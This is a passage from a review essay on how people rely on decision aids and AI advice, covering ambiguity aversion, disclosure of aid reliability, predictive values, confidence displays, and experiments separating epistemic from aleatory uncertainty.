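| Hard | 60% | 0.25 | 0.33 |

In all three of their studies, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that higher confidence improved scores on easy questions and worsened them on hard ones. They suggest drawing attention to chance where people tend to be overconfident, and to what is knowable where they tend to be underconfident. An operator might benefit from a reminder that mines and rocks often look alike when contacts are small, but the same reminder could make her needlessly hesitant about large, clear contacts.

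### Ambiguity aversion as distaste for betting on one's ignorance

Some people dislike unknown odds, as noted in the comparison of aids A and B. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. In Ellsberg's 1961 demonstration, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they choose.

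*Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum, 2021) argues that people dislike betting on something they do not know but could in principle know. On this view, adding chance to a bet can make it more attractive. A competing explanation is that people dislike gambles with two stages, such as an unknown mixture followed by a random draw. To separate these explanations, Fox and colleagues added a third bet, on which colour is in the majority in an urn of unknown composition. Someone with no reason to favour either colour has a 50% chance of winning any of the three bets, but the third has only one stage and its uncertainty is entirely epistemic.

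In an online study of 200 people, 113 preferred betting on the urn with known proportions to betting on either a single draw from the unknown urn or that urn's majority colour. Of these 113, 65% preferred the single draw to the majority colour. In a study of 567 German students, some of whom could win a real prize, 315 preferred the known urn to both alternatives, and 56% of them preferred the single draw to the majority colour. Both results favour the epistemic explanation, but 44% of the 315 students preferred the majority colour.

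In another study, some participants even accepted a lower chance of winning. The 132 students said which of two German states was larger and then chose between two gambles. The first paid €100 if their answer was right. The second gave them a 90% chance of €100 if they were right and a 10% chance if they were wrong. A student who was 80% sure would have an 80% chance of winning with the first gamble but only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% with the second. Even so, 36% chose the second gamble after an easy question and 55% after a hard one.

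The wording of the gamble also mattered. In a study of 404 people, 47% chose the second gamble when its description resembled the one above. Only 8% chose it when the description said there was a 10% chance that their answer would be switched, although the chance of winning was the same. Fox and colleagues conclude that chance is more attractive when it looks separate from the person's own answer. Mentioning the switch may also have made it easier to see that the gamble was bad.

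People who feel knowledgeable can have the opposite preference. Fox and colleagues describe a study by Heath and Tversky in which students who knew about football but not politics preferred betting on their football predictions to a chance gamble with the same probability of winning, but preferred the chance gamble to betting on their political predictions. One explanation is that people expect credit for being right about a subject they know and blame for being wrong about one they do not, but attribute random results to luck. Ambiguity aversion also weakens or disappears when people evaluate one urn without a better-known one for comparison.

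### What this predicts for people who use decision aids

Participants in these studies judged sports, weather and trivia questions or chose between gambles, all without advice from a machine. Any predictions about decision aids are therefore inferences that experiments with aids could prove wrong.

If a task seems knowable, an operator has reason to ask whether the aid has better information than she does. The web appendix on investors reports related evidence from 175 investors who had a human financial adviser. Those who saw the stock market as more knowable paid higher fees relative to their investments, but the fees were not reliably related to how random they thought the market was. An operator new to a seabed might likewise rely more on an aid if she thinks it was trained on data from that seabed. One who has worked there for years might prefer her own judgement, as the football experts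 did, even if the aid is equally accurate.

If the task seems random, the operator might tolerate the aid's errors as bad luck, or she might decide that no adviser can help and ignore the aid. A perception of randomness therefore does not by itself predict whether she will follow the advice. Ignoring the aid can also be a mistake. An aid that is right about 60% of small contacts is still worth following if she would be right about only 55% of them and cannot tell which recommendations are wrong.

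Her view of the task could also affect how she responds to an early error. In the earlier example, a mistake at the start was a reason to stop following aid B but not aid A. An operator who takes every error as a sign of missing knowledge might abandon A, a good aid, while one who puts every error down to luck might keep following B, a poor one.

An operator might also search for a pattern in errors that have none. Fox and Ulkumen cite evidence that such searches explain why people often divide their choices between two options in proportion to how often each succeeds, instead of always choosing the better one. If an operator knows that an aid is wrong one time in five and tries to guess which times, she might reverse 20% of its recommendations. If her guesses are no better than random, her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, compared with 80% for always following the aid.

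If a contact seems knowable, she might also give too much weight to her own evidence. Suppose her impression favours a rock by three to one, while an aid that is right 80% of the time marks the contact as a mine, which favours a mine by four to one. She should follow the aid. But if she treats her own evidence as if k were 1.5, her odds of three to one become about 5.2 to one, and she overrules it. This would happen only if she exaggerated her own evidence more than the aid's, because applying the same k to both would turn the aid's four to one into eight to one. She might plausibly do this if she thinks of her impression as a belief about this contact and of the aid's 80% as a frequency over many contacts. This could contribute to the disuse of accurate aids described earlier.

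## What happens when operators are told how reliable an aid is

If people underuse a good aid partly because they doubt it, telling them how good it is should make them use it more. But even in theory, reducing operators' uncertainty about an aid won't always make them rely on it more, because they may learn that it is worse than they thought.

Learning an aid's true reliability should lower some operators' reliance on it and raise others', depending on how accurate they are alone. Aid B is equally likely to have a rate of 95% or 65%. The operator in the earlier example, who is right on 75% of contacts alone, should always follow B while its rate is unknown. Once she learns the rate, she should follow B only if it is 95%, which halves her reliance on average and makes her more accurate. A more skilled operator, who is right on 85% of contacts alone, should never follow B while its rate is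 unknown. Once she learns the rate, she should also follow B only if it is 95%, so she follows it half the time on average and her expected accuracy rises from 85% to 90%.

Operators can learn how reliable an aid is by using it, by reading a statement of its overall record, or by looking at a confidence display, which gives an estimate of how likely the aid is to be right in each case.

### Learning from experience

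Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, tested how people respond when an aid's reliability changes and nobody tells them. Participants played geological surveyors and judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49. They gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation, and then kept or changed their answer. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. The researchers told participants only that the aid was not always accurate. They recruited 139 people online and analysed data from the 80 whose first answers were right at least 56.7% of the time.

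Holland and colleagues measured dependence on the aid as the switch fraction, counting only trials where the participant's first answer differed from the aid's advice. The switch fraction rose by about 2 percentage points per block in the group whose aid improved and fell by about 3 points per block in the other group. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Trust did not differ between the groups or change significantly over the experiment.

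Participants may have noticed how good the aid was and adjusted their behaviour without changing their reported attitude. But the result could also have come about without any learning, because people are often less sure of their wrong answers and may give them up more easily. For example, a participant who is right 70% of the time before she sees the advice will be wrong in 30% of her disagreements with an aid that is right half the time, and in all of her disagreements with a perfect aid. If she switches in 40% of the disagreements where she was wrong and 20% of those where she was right, her switch fraction rises from 26% to 40% as the aid improves, even though her opinion of it never changes. This increase is about as large as the one in the experiment.

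Holland and colleagues suspect that participants also lacked the feedback they needed to judge their own performance. Without feedback, the main clue to an aid's quality is how often it agrees with a participant's own first answer. If the errors of the participant who is right 70% of the time were independent of the aid's, agreement would rise by only 4 percentage points per block. Chance alone typically moves the agreement rate in a block of 50 trials by about 7 points. In an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and others with the same changes in reliability, trust declined in the group whose aid was getting better.

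Operators hunting for mines get plenty of feedback about software's false alarms but very little about its misses. At its setting with fewer false alarms, the software in Knocton and colleagues' experiment marked 78% of the mines and wrongly marked 12% of the images without mines. If one contact in a hundred at sea is a mine, software with these rates would raise about 119 false alarms in 1,000 contacts and miss about two mines. An operator can discover a false alarm by examining the marked contact closely, but she may never hear about a missed mine.

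*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how people's estimates of an aid's reliability depend on how much experience they have with it and how noticeable its errors are. It distinguishes sensitivity from calibration. An operator whose estimate falls from 70% to 60% when the aid's true reliability falls from 90% to 80% is sensitive to the change but badly calibrated. She would rely on the aid less when it got worse, but she would underuse it throughout.

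### Stating the aid's overall record

Telling operators how an aid has performed can give them information that would take them a long time to collect. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reviews several experiments that tested this kind of disclosure. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and others, participants searched 200 slides for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an aid. The experimenters then told half of them how many errors the aid had made, and these participants rated it more favourably. In an experiment by Walliser and others, participants worked with four unmanned aircraft that had target-recognition software. Those who knew how often the software was right used it more appropriately and performed better.

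The ratings may have been higher because an exact count offsets the influence of a few memorable errors. If so, a count should lower the ratings of an aid whose errors mostly went unnoticed.

An overall figure can also hide differences in reliability between an aid's outputs. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied an aid that helped participants tell friendly soldiers from hostile ones. Its "friendly" response was always right, but a soldier it labelled "unknown" could be friendly, hostile or neutral. The experimenters told half the participants how likely the "unknown" response was to be correct, and Du and colleagues report that this had a positive effect on trust and reliance. Participants given only an overall success rate would have had reason to doubt the "friendly" response too, even though it was never wrong.

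### Hit rates and predictive values

Manufacturers and testers often describe a detection aid by its hit rate, the share of real signals for which it raises an alarm. An operator who has just heard an alarm needs to know the probability that it is true, which is called the positive predictive value. The table shows how the two measures differ, using 50 trials of the less reliable of two threat detectors in an experiment by Du and colleagues.

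| Detector's output | Threat present | No threat | How often the output was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger" | 13 | 11 | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Silence | 2 | 24 | 24 of 26 (92%) |
| Share classified correctly | 13 of 15 (87%) | 24 of 35 (69%) | 37 of 50 (74%) |

The detector found 13 of the 15 threats, a hit rate of 87%. It gave 24 alarms, and those 13 were the only correct ones, so its positive predictive value was 54%. It stayed silent on 69% of the trials without a threat (its correct rejection rate), and 92% of its silences were correct (its negative predictive value).

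To get from a hit rate to a predictive value, the operator also has to know how common the signals are. Bayes' rule gives

probability that an alarm is true = (hit rate × share of signals) / (hit rate × share of signals + false-alarm rate × share of non-signals)

In Knocton and colleagues' experiment, where half the images contained a mine, the software marked 78% of the mines, and 87% of its marks were right. If only one in a hundred contacts were a mine, the same software would still mark 78% of the mines, but only 6% of its marks would be right. In 10,000 contacts, it would correctly mark 78 mines and wrongly mark 1,188 other objects.

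Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that correctly classifies 95% of bags that contain a threat and 95% of bags that don't. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of the alarms are real. A security officer who took the 95% to be the chance that an alarm is real would overestimate that chance about sixfold. Alarms can still be worth checking when most of them are false. If one mark in sixteen on a sonar image is a real mine, for example, checking all sixteen is worthwhile when a missed mine could sink a ship.

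Du and colleagues tested which of these figures help operators, using data from 60 students who did two tasks at once. In each ten-second trial, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle at the centre of one screen and looked for a person in four drone photographs on another. They could see only one screen at a time, and switching took half a second. The detector announced "Danger" if it found a threat and otherwise stayed silent. Participants could act on its output at once or check the photographs first.

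Each participant used the detector in the table for 50 trials and a better one that was right 90% of the time for another 50. One group learned each detector's overall success rate, another learned its predictive values, and the third learned its hit rate and correct rejection rate. Participants practised calculating their group's figures until they got them right, and the figures stayed on the screen throughout. The table shows how often each group acted on an output without checking it.

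| Information | Detector's reliability | Reported a threat after "Danger" without checking | Accepted silence without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 74% | 32% | 47% |
| Predictive values | 74% | 18% | 84% |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 74% | 33% | 38% |
| Overall success rate | 90% | 58% | 80% |
| Predictive values | 90% | 48% | 91% |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 90% | 55% | 60% |

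With the less reliable detector, participants who knew the predictive values accepted silences 66 percentage points more often than alarms. The gap was 15 points for those who knew the overall success rate and 5 points for those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates. Knowing the predictive values significantly increased acceptance of silences. It may also have made participants more cautious about alarms, but those differences were not significant.

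The hit and correct rejection rates, which were 87% and 69% for the less reliable detector, could easily have misled participants. Someone who mistook them for the chances that an alarm and a silence were right would have thought alarms more trustworthy, although silences were right far more often. Participants also had to estimate how common threats were, because the experimenters did not tell them.

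Du and colleagues judge participants' behaviour by how closely it matched the predictive values. By this standard, if silences are right 92% of the time, participants should leave 92% of them unchecked. This resembles the probability matching described earlier, and it is not the best policy for someone who cannot tell which silences are wrong. That person should check all of them or none, depending on whether the benefits of a check outweigh its drawbacks.

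The experiment's scoring rules allow a rough estimate of the gain from checking the detectors. Finding a threat within two seconds earned 4 points. The less reliable detector missed a threat in 2 of the 26 cases where it gave no alarm, so checking one of these cases gained about 0.3 points on average. For the better detector, the gain was about 0.1 points. Rejecting a false alarm earned 5 points, and 11 of the less reliable detector's 24 alarms were false, so checking one of its alarms could gain up to 2.3 points on average.

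Participants should therefore have accepted every silence, unless checking barely reduced their tracking performance. The group with predictive values came closest by this standard too. Du and colleagues think participants checked alarms too often, partly because they found the tracking task boring, but by this standard frequent checking may have been sensible with the less reliable detector.

Neither trust nor accuracy in finding threats differed significantly between the groups. The main benefit was in tracking scores, which were lowest in the group given hit and correct rejection rates, probably because its members spent more time away from the tracking screen. All three groups received some figures, so the experiment does not show whether a hit rate is worse than no information. In an earlier study reviewed by Du and colleagues, Bagheri and Jamieson gave participants a hit rate in words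 such as "slightly under 100%". These participants showed no sign of a benefit compared with those in a previous study who received no such information.

### Knowing why an aid errs

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) found in *The role of trust in automation reliance* that information about an aid can also lead people to rely on it too much. In three studies, students at Cameron University searched slides of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an aid. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Those who were told why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted.

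Telling operators why an aid makes errors tells them little about how often it makes them. Suppose an operator who is right 75% of the time on her own learns that her sonar software sometimes mistakes boulders for mines because they cast similar shadows. When she sees it make this mistake, she won't have to wonder whether it is broken. If the software is right 95% of the time, the explanation helps her, since she might otherwise have stopped using it. But if it is right only 65% of the time, the explanation may reassure her enough to rely on it when she would be more accurate alone.

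The operator is uncertain about why the aid fails and how often it fails, and both uncertainties are epistemic. The explanation reduces only the first. It would improve her decisions if she could use it to recognize the contacts that the aid is likely to get wrong, or if she also learned the error rate.

Telling people in advance how likely an error is can also soften its effect on trust. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, describe an experiment with an automated car that malfunctioned. Trust in the car fell temporarily, but not among people who had been told the probability of a malfunction beforehand. Unlike an explanation, a stated probability gives people a reason to distrust the car if it fails much more often than they were told.

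### Confidence in each case

An overall reliability figure does not help an operator decide which advice to reject. In the earlier example of a case-by-case display, the sonar software showed 60% beside small contacts, which were a third of the total, and 90% beside the rest. An operator who is right on 75% of both kinds would be 80% accurate if she always followed the software, and 85% accurate if she used her own judgement for the small contacts.

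If the operator is right on only 55% of small contacts, the display does not make her more accurate, but she could still use it to decide where to request another sonar pass.

Experiments have produced mixed results. Du and colleagues count a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter among the successes. Pilots in that study used a neural-network aid to deal with icing, and telling them how likely the aid was to be right helped them adjust their trust and reliance and improved performance. Du and colleagues also review studies of graded alarms, in which "warning" might mean a higher probability of a threat than "caution". People generally trusted and followed the higher-probability alarms more.

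In a 2017 study by Fletcher and others, participants looked for targets among simulated sonar returns, and rings on the display showed how likely each return was to be a target. The rings did not seem to make participants better at telling targets from noise. This fits Bartlett and McCarley's finding, described earlier, that people gained nothing from seeing how strong an aid's evidence was.

Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, found that showing people an AI system's probabilities modestly improved their accuracy in labelling photographs of plants and animals. The 201 online participants chose one of six labels for each of 32 photographs, saw the system's ranking of the same labels, and chose again. About half also saw the probability that the system gave each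 label, as a number and a coloured bar. After seeing the advice, this group was right on 57% of the photographs, compared with 52% for those who saw only the ranking. The group's confidence was not significantly higher.

These participants seem to have chosen the system's first label more often, rather than learned when to reject its advice. The first label was right for 59% of the photographs, so participants would have done slightly better by always choosing it. Seeing the probabilities brought their accuracy closer to 59% and reduced its standard deviation across participants from 9 percentage points to 5, as expected if more people were copying the first label. Accuracy also improved more for plants (7 points), which participants said they knew less about, than for animals (4 points).

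More reliance was appropriate here because participants were right on only 36% of the photographs before they saw the advice. Relying more on a weaker system could do harm. Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and others as evidence that people with little knowledge of a subject are especially likely to rely too much on a system when it gives uncertainty information. A figure such as 87% may persuade someone who cannot judge the advice, even if it is poorly calibrated.

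A confidence display may also change how people respond to an error. Kox and colleagues showed videos of two house searches, each guided by a different drone, to 64 civilians and 65 military participants. At the start of each floor, the drone reported whether it had detected danger and advised moving carefully or proceeding normally. One drone also stated how certain it was. Halfway through each search, the drone gave wrong advice.

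Both civilian and military participants trusted the drone more when it stated its certainty. Stating its certainty also reduced the fall in civilians' trust after the wrong advice, but had no such effect on military participants. A smaller fall is reasonable if the stated certainty is calibrated. The participants only watched the videos and reported their trust, so the studies do not show whether they would have followed the drone's next advice.

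### Attention and workload

Reading a confidence display takes attention, but the display can also show an operator when she can safely attend to something else. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested this in a driving simulator. Participants did other tasks while a highly automated system drove, and they had to work with it to stay safe. Some saw a symbol indicating when the automation was uncertain.

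When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision than drivers without it. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit an obstacle if nothing changed. Drivers with the symbol also seemed more aware of the traffic situation and of the system's fallibility. Although they gave the system higher trust ratings, their longer time to collision suggests that they relied on it less when it was failing.

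Kox and colleagues describe another experiment on automated driving in which uncertainty information seemed to save attention. Drivers who had it spent more time on tasks other than driving and also took over faster when they needed to.

Du and colleagues' experiment suggests how much attention such information can save. The better detector gave no alarm on 32 of 50 trials and missed a threat on only one of them. A participant who checked all 32 would have lost 32 seconds to switching screens, plus the time spent looking at the photographs, to find one person. Checking the 18 alarms would have exposed four false ones. From the predictive values, 97% for silence and 78% for alarms, participants could tell that checking was more likely to be useful after an alarm. These values were the same on every trial, so participants did not have to keep rereading them.

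An operator has to read a case-by-case display for every case. In the sonar example, the display prevents five errors in every hundred contacts for the operator who is right on 75% of the small ones, so she reads it 20 times for each error prevented. The operator who is right on only 55% of small contacts reads it just as often but prevents no errors, unless she uses it to request more sonar passes. Whether the first operator's effort is worthwhile depends on what else she could be doing and how serious the errors are.

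The layout of a display also affects how useful it is. Du and colleagues describe a follow-up to Wang and colleagues' study, in which Neyedli and others compared four ways of showing soldiers how reliable the combat identification aid was. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined this information with the aid's identification than when it showed the two separately. A separate display may be harder to use because people have to look in two places and connect what they see. A random mesh pattern also worked better than a pie chart.

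Some displays may add little to decision time. In the experiment by Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues, participants spent an average of about 10 seconds on each photograph after receiving the advice, whether or not they saw the probabilities. But time doesn't fully measure workload, because people can work harder without taking longer. These participants also had only one task, whereas a pilot or driver who stops to read a percentage may miss something outside.

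### Earnings ranges for gig drivers

Most of these experiments lasted no more than two hours and had little effect on participants' lives. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) studied 51 gig drivers who worked through apps such as Uber and DoorDash. A scheduling tool recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The drivers used it on up to seven working days over two weeks, and the researchers compared four ways of presenting the estimates.

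The reference version gave average earnings for the week, and the second gave an average for each day. The third added a range to the weekly estimate, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. The fourth showed the same range with hedged wording, describing what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn. All four also showed estimates for each hour, with ranges in the third and fourth.

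In the table, trust is measured from 1 to 5. Continued use is the estimated probability that a driver planned to use the tool at least as much the next day and then completed the next day's survey. The last two columns come from statistical models that also include how accurate drivers found the tool, so the differences between rows matter more than the values themselves.

| Version | Trust before use | Daily trust | Continued use |
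|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| Range | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Range with hedged wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 |

Drivers who saw the plain range trusted the tool significantly more at the start than those who saw only the weekly average, but their continued use was not significantly higher. Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to reduce trust by making the tool's errors more visible. Drivers who saw the hedged range reported the lowest daily trust but were significantly more likely than the reference group to keep using the tool.

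One explanation is that the hedged wording gave drivers more realistic expectations, so a bad day was less likely to discourage them. At the same level of trust, drivers were about 21 percentage points more likely to continue after a day when they felt they had earned at least as much as the tool estimated.

These results are fragile because each version had only about 13 drivers, 18 of the 51 did not complete all seven days, and the differences in continued use were only just statistically significant. Continued use also doesn't mean that drivers followed the advice. A driver could look at the schedule every day and still work whenever he liked, as some of those interviewed afterwards did.

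The interviews suggest that drivers did not always read the ranges as the researchers intended. Of the four interviewed drivers who had seen a range, three said they focused to some extent on the high figure. Two thought the low figure was too low and found it hard to believe that anyone could earn so little. One of them lost trust in the tool largely for this reason. The low figure came from the worst tenth of past earnings, so it mostly reflected variation between drivers and days, which is largely aleatory for someone planning a week's work. The driver who lost trust seems to have taken it as a sign that the tool lacked information.

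## Whether the source of the uncertainty changes reliance

The aid's lack of knowledge may have put the gig driver off more than unpredictable outcomes did. If people generally react this way, telling them the cause of the uncertainty should change how much they rely on an aid, even when the amount of uncertainty stays the same.

Holstein and colleagues give the example of someone buying an expensive city home who asks an aunt for advice. The aunt, who sells houses in the countryside, gives a wide price range. The buyer might treat the range differently if the aunt said she had never priced a home like this one than if she said prices of such homes vary a lot. The researchers tested whether people make this distinction with AI advice in two online experiments, each with 80 people living in the United States.

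The researchers considered three ways people might respond to uncertainty in the advice they receive. People might rely on the advice less as uncertainty grows, whatever its source. They might rely less on advice with one kind of uncertainty than with the other, by the same margin at every level of uncertainty. Or they might treat the two kinds alike when uncertainty is low and differently when it is high.

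### One price range with two explanations

In the first experiment, participants estimated the prices of 12 houses from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the typical household income in the area. They then saw a price range from a simulated AI system and could revise their estimates. The range extended between 3% and 90% on either side of the system's estimate. With 3% uncertainty, an estimate of $100,000 became a range from $97,000 to $103,000.

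Half the participants learned that the system had "data uncertainty" (aleatory uncertainty), and the other half learned that it had "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic uncertainty). Each group first completed a tutorial on where its kind of uncertainty comes from and how to reduce it. Only participants who answered every question about the tutorial correctly went on to the main task.

Participants relied less on the advice as the uncertainty increased. Each additional 10 percentage points of uncertainty reduced the weight of advice by about 0.034 under the aleatory label and by an estimated 0.051 under the epistemic label, but the difference between the labels was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

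Those figures apply to participants whose first estimate was outside the system's range. The table shows the weights of advice for first estimates outside and inside the range, calculated from the reported coefficients.

| Uncertainty | Outside, aleatory label | Outside, epistemic label | Inside, aleatory label | Inside, epistemic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ±45% | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
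| ±90% | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Holstein and colleagues also report that the label by itself had no effect (coefficient −0.003, p = 0.95). But their model lets the label's effect vary with the amount of uncertainty, so this coefficient estimates the effect at zero uncertainty, where there is no uncertainty to label. At ±45%, close to the experiment's average, the estimated weight of advice is about 0.08 lower under the epistemic label for first estimates outside the range.

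The experiment was too small to show whether this difference is real. The 95% interval for the difference in slopes runs from about −0.36 to 0.02, so the data are compatible with no difference, but also with reliance falling twice as fast under the epistemic label. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if reliance fell about 80% faster under one label than under the other.

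### When the first estimate is already in the range

Holstein and colleagues measured reliance as how far participants moved their estimates towards the midpoint of the range. As the table shows, participants whose first estimate was already inside the range moved much less, and the amount of uncertainty hardly affected how far they moved.

This can distort simple averages, because wide ranges contain more first estimates than narrow ones. Suppose 10% of first estimates fall inside the range when it is narrow and 60% when it is wide. If people always give the advice a weight of 0.72 when their estimate is outside the range and 0.32 when it is inside, the average weight falls from 0.68 to 0.48 as the range widens, although nobody has become more sceptical of the advice. The statistical model separates the two situations, so this distortion does not explain the coefficient of −0.338, but it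 does make some of the simpler comparisons in the second experiment harder to interpret.

People may also take a range as confirmation of their first estimate if it contains that estimate. Holstein and colleagues point out that this becomes more likely as the system's uncertainty grows. A range as wide as $100,000 to $500,000 would contain almost any guess at the price of an ordinary house.

### Splitting the uncertainty into two parts

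In the second experiment, participants learned about both kinds of uncertainty and then priced 16 homes. Everyone saw a price range that reflected the total uncertainty. Half the participants also saw separate ratings of the system's aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, each given as very low, low, high or very high. Each of the 16 possible combinations of ratings appeared once.

The average weight of advice was 0.475 among participants who saw only the range and 0.446 among those who also saw the ratings, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.315).

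Among participants who saw the ratings, reliance fell as either rating rose. The table shows the change in the weight of advice compared with a rating of "very low", for participants whose first estimate was outside the range.

| Rating | Aleatory uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| High | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Very high | −0.27 | −0.24 |

None of the differences between the two columns was statistically significant. They were also in the opposite direction from those in the first experiment, with aleatory uncertainty reducing reliance slightly more than epistemic uncertainty did.

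Participants could have produced this pattern without reading the ratings. The range widened when either kind of uncertainty increased, so participants who looked only at the range would have relied less on the automation as either rating rose and would have seemed to treat the two kinds alike.

An exploratory analysis suggests that the ratings had some effect. When one kind of uncertainty was high or very high, participants who saw the ratings rejected the advice more often than those who saw only the range. After correction for multiple comparisons, this difference was significant for aleatory uncertainty (p = 0.026) but not quite for epistemic uncertainty (p = 0.053). The words "very high" may have drawn attention to the uncertainty regardless of its source. If rejection means giving the advice zero weight, as Holstein and colleagues use the term elsewhere, the rejections also include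 participants who kept a first estimate that was already inside the range.

Holstein and colleagues conclude that people distinguish between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty when they see only one, but not when they see both. They suggest that people take epistemic uncertainty shown alone as a direct sign of gaps in the system's knowledge, but treat it as just another component of the total when it appears beside aleatory uncertainty.

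Their results do not support such a firm conclusion. The difference between the labels was not significant in the first experiment, and they report no test of whether it was larger than the difference in the second. The experiments also differed in their tutorials, the number of homes and the way the system described its uncertainty. They suggest showing clinicians only epistemic uncertainty when a diagnostic system encounters a rare condition. This may be sensible for other reasons, but these experiments provide little evidence for it.

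### How much each kind should reduce reliance

Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine whether participants' reliance made their estimates more accurate. A simple model shows how each kind of uncertainty should affect the weight of advice.

Imagine that a person and an aid both estimate a house's price from the same list of features. Each may misjudge the average price of houses with those features, and their misjudgements are independent. The actual price also varies around the average in a way that neither can predict. The weight of advice that gives the smallest expected squared error is

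best weight = person's variance / (person's variance + aid's variance)

Each variance measures only how far the person or the aid tends to misjudge the average. The formula omits the unpredictable variation in prices because that variation adds the same expected error whatever the weight.

If the person's misjudgements have a standard deviation of 60,000 and the aid's have one of 30,000, the best weight on the aid's estimate is 0.8. If the aid has data on fewer houses of this type and the standard deviation of its misjudgements rises to 60,000, the best weight falls to 0.5. But if that standard deviation stays at 30,000 and prices themselves become more variable, the best weight remains 0.8, even though an accurate price range would be much wider.

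A person with the same information as the aid should therefore rely on it less when its epistemic uncertainty is high, but not when only its aleatory uncertainty is high. This changes if the person has information that the aid lacks. In the earlier example, a view of the park accounted for a standard deviation of 40,000 in price. If the person can see the view and the aid has no record of it, that variation counts as part of the aid's error, and the best weight falls from 0.8 to about 0.59.

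By this standard, participants in the first experiment had little reason to reduce their reliance under the aleatory label, unless they thought they had information about the houses that the system lacked. A steeper fall in reliance under the epistemic label would have been sensible. If the estimated difference between the labels' effects is real, it is in the right direction but too small.

However, the simulated advice did not match what the labels implied. In the first experiment, the midpoint missed the true price by three quarters of the stated uncertainty under both labels. At ±80%, for example, it was 60% too high or too low. A participant who kept following the advice because its uncertainty was labelled aleatory would have made poor estimates.

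In the second experiment, the midpoint's error tended to grow with epistemic uncertainty but not with aleatory uncertainty. Participants could have improved their estimates by giving less weight to advice rated high in epistemic uncertainty than to advice rated high in aleatory uncertainty, but their reliance did not differ significantly in this way.

### A stronger effect of aleatory uncertainty

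Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, found that aleatory uncertainty reduced reliance more than epistemic uncertainty did. Their 240 participants predicted health insurance costs in two stages with the help of an AI system. Showing either kind of uncertainty significantly reduced reliance on the system's predictions compared with showing none. Here too, participants relied less on the system when it communicated its uncertainty but rated it as slightly more satisfying and useful.

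*Layers of Uncertainty* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, appears to describe the same experiment, with the same task and number of participants, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence. The earlier paper reports that high uncertainty of either kind reduced trust, while low uncertainty raised it above the level for predictions shown alone. This makes sense if people who are told nothing about uncertainty assume a moderate amount. These results also mean that the overall effect of an uncertainty display depends on how often the aid is unsure.

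If participants had no relevant information beyond what the system used, then according to the formula, aleatory uncertainty should have had a smaller effect than epistemic uncertainty, not a larger one. Several things could explain why the result differs from Holstein and colleagues'.

The difference between the studies may be smaller than it looks. In Holstein and colleagues' second experiment, the average weight of advice was about 0.05 lower when aleatory uncertainty was very high than when epistemic uncertainty was very high. The 95% interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.04 higher, so their data fit both no difference and a modest extra effect of aleatory uncertainty. Asrzad and colleagues had three times as many participants, so they were more likely to detect such an effect.

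The amount of uncertainty could also matter. Holstein and colleagues' first experiment used the same set of price ranges for both labels. If the aleatory uncertainty in the insurance task was larger, or if "randomness" sounded worse than "limited knowledge", participants would have had a reason unrelated to the source to rely less on the predictions.

House prices may also seem less random than medical costs because buyers and sellers can look up what similar homes have cost. People may therefore be more likely to decide that no adviser can help with medical costs.

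Reliance may also depend on how well participants understand the two kinds of uncertainty. In *Navigating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, an earlier outline of the research, Asrzad and colleagues proposed comparing people with different levels of expertise in machine learning. Holstein and colleagues excluded people who failed questions about the terms, so their participants at least knew the definitions. Those participants could still have known that more examples would reduce epistemic uncertainty without knowing how it should affect the weight they gave to advice.

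### Unpredictable tasks and the hope of a perfect answer

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. People were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when chance made the outcome harder to predict.

*What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article about the research published by Chicago Booth, at the authors' university, describes some of the studies. Participants chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's in tasks with different amounts of uncertainty. The algorithm always used the best possible strategy, so neither more data nor a better model would have improved its forecasts. As the uncertainty increased, participants became more likely to choose their own forecasts, even when they recognized that the algorithm was more accurate on average.

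Dietvorst and Bharti attribute this to diminishing sensitivity to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one off by 2 feels larger than the difference between one off by 10 and one off by 12. People who feel this way will accept some very bad forecasts for a better chance of a near-perfect one.

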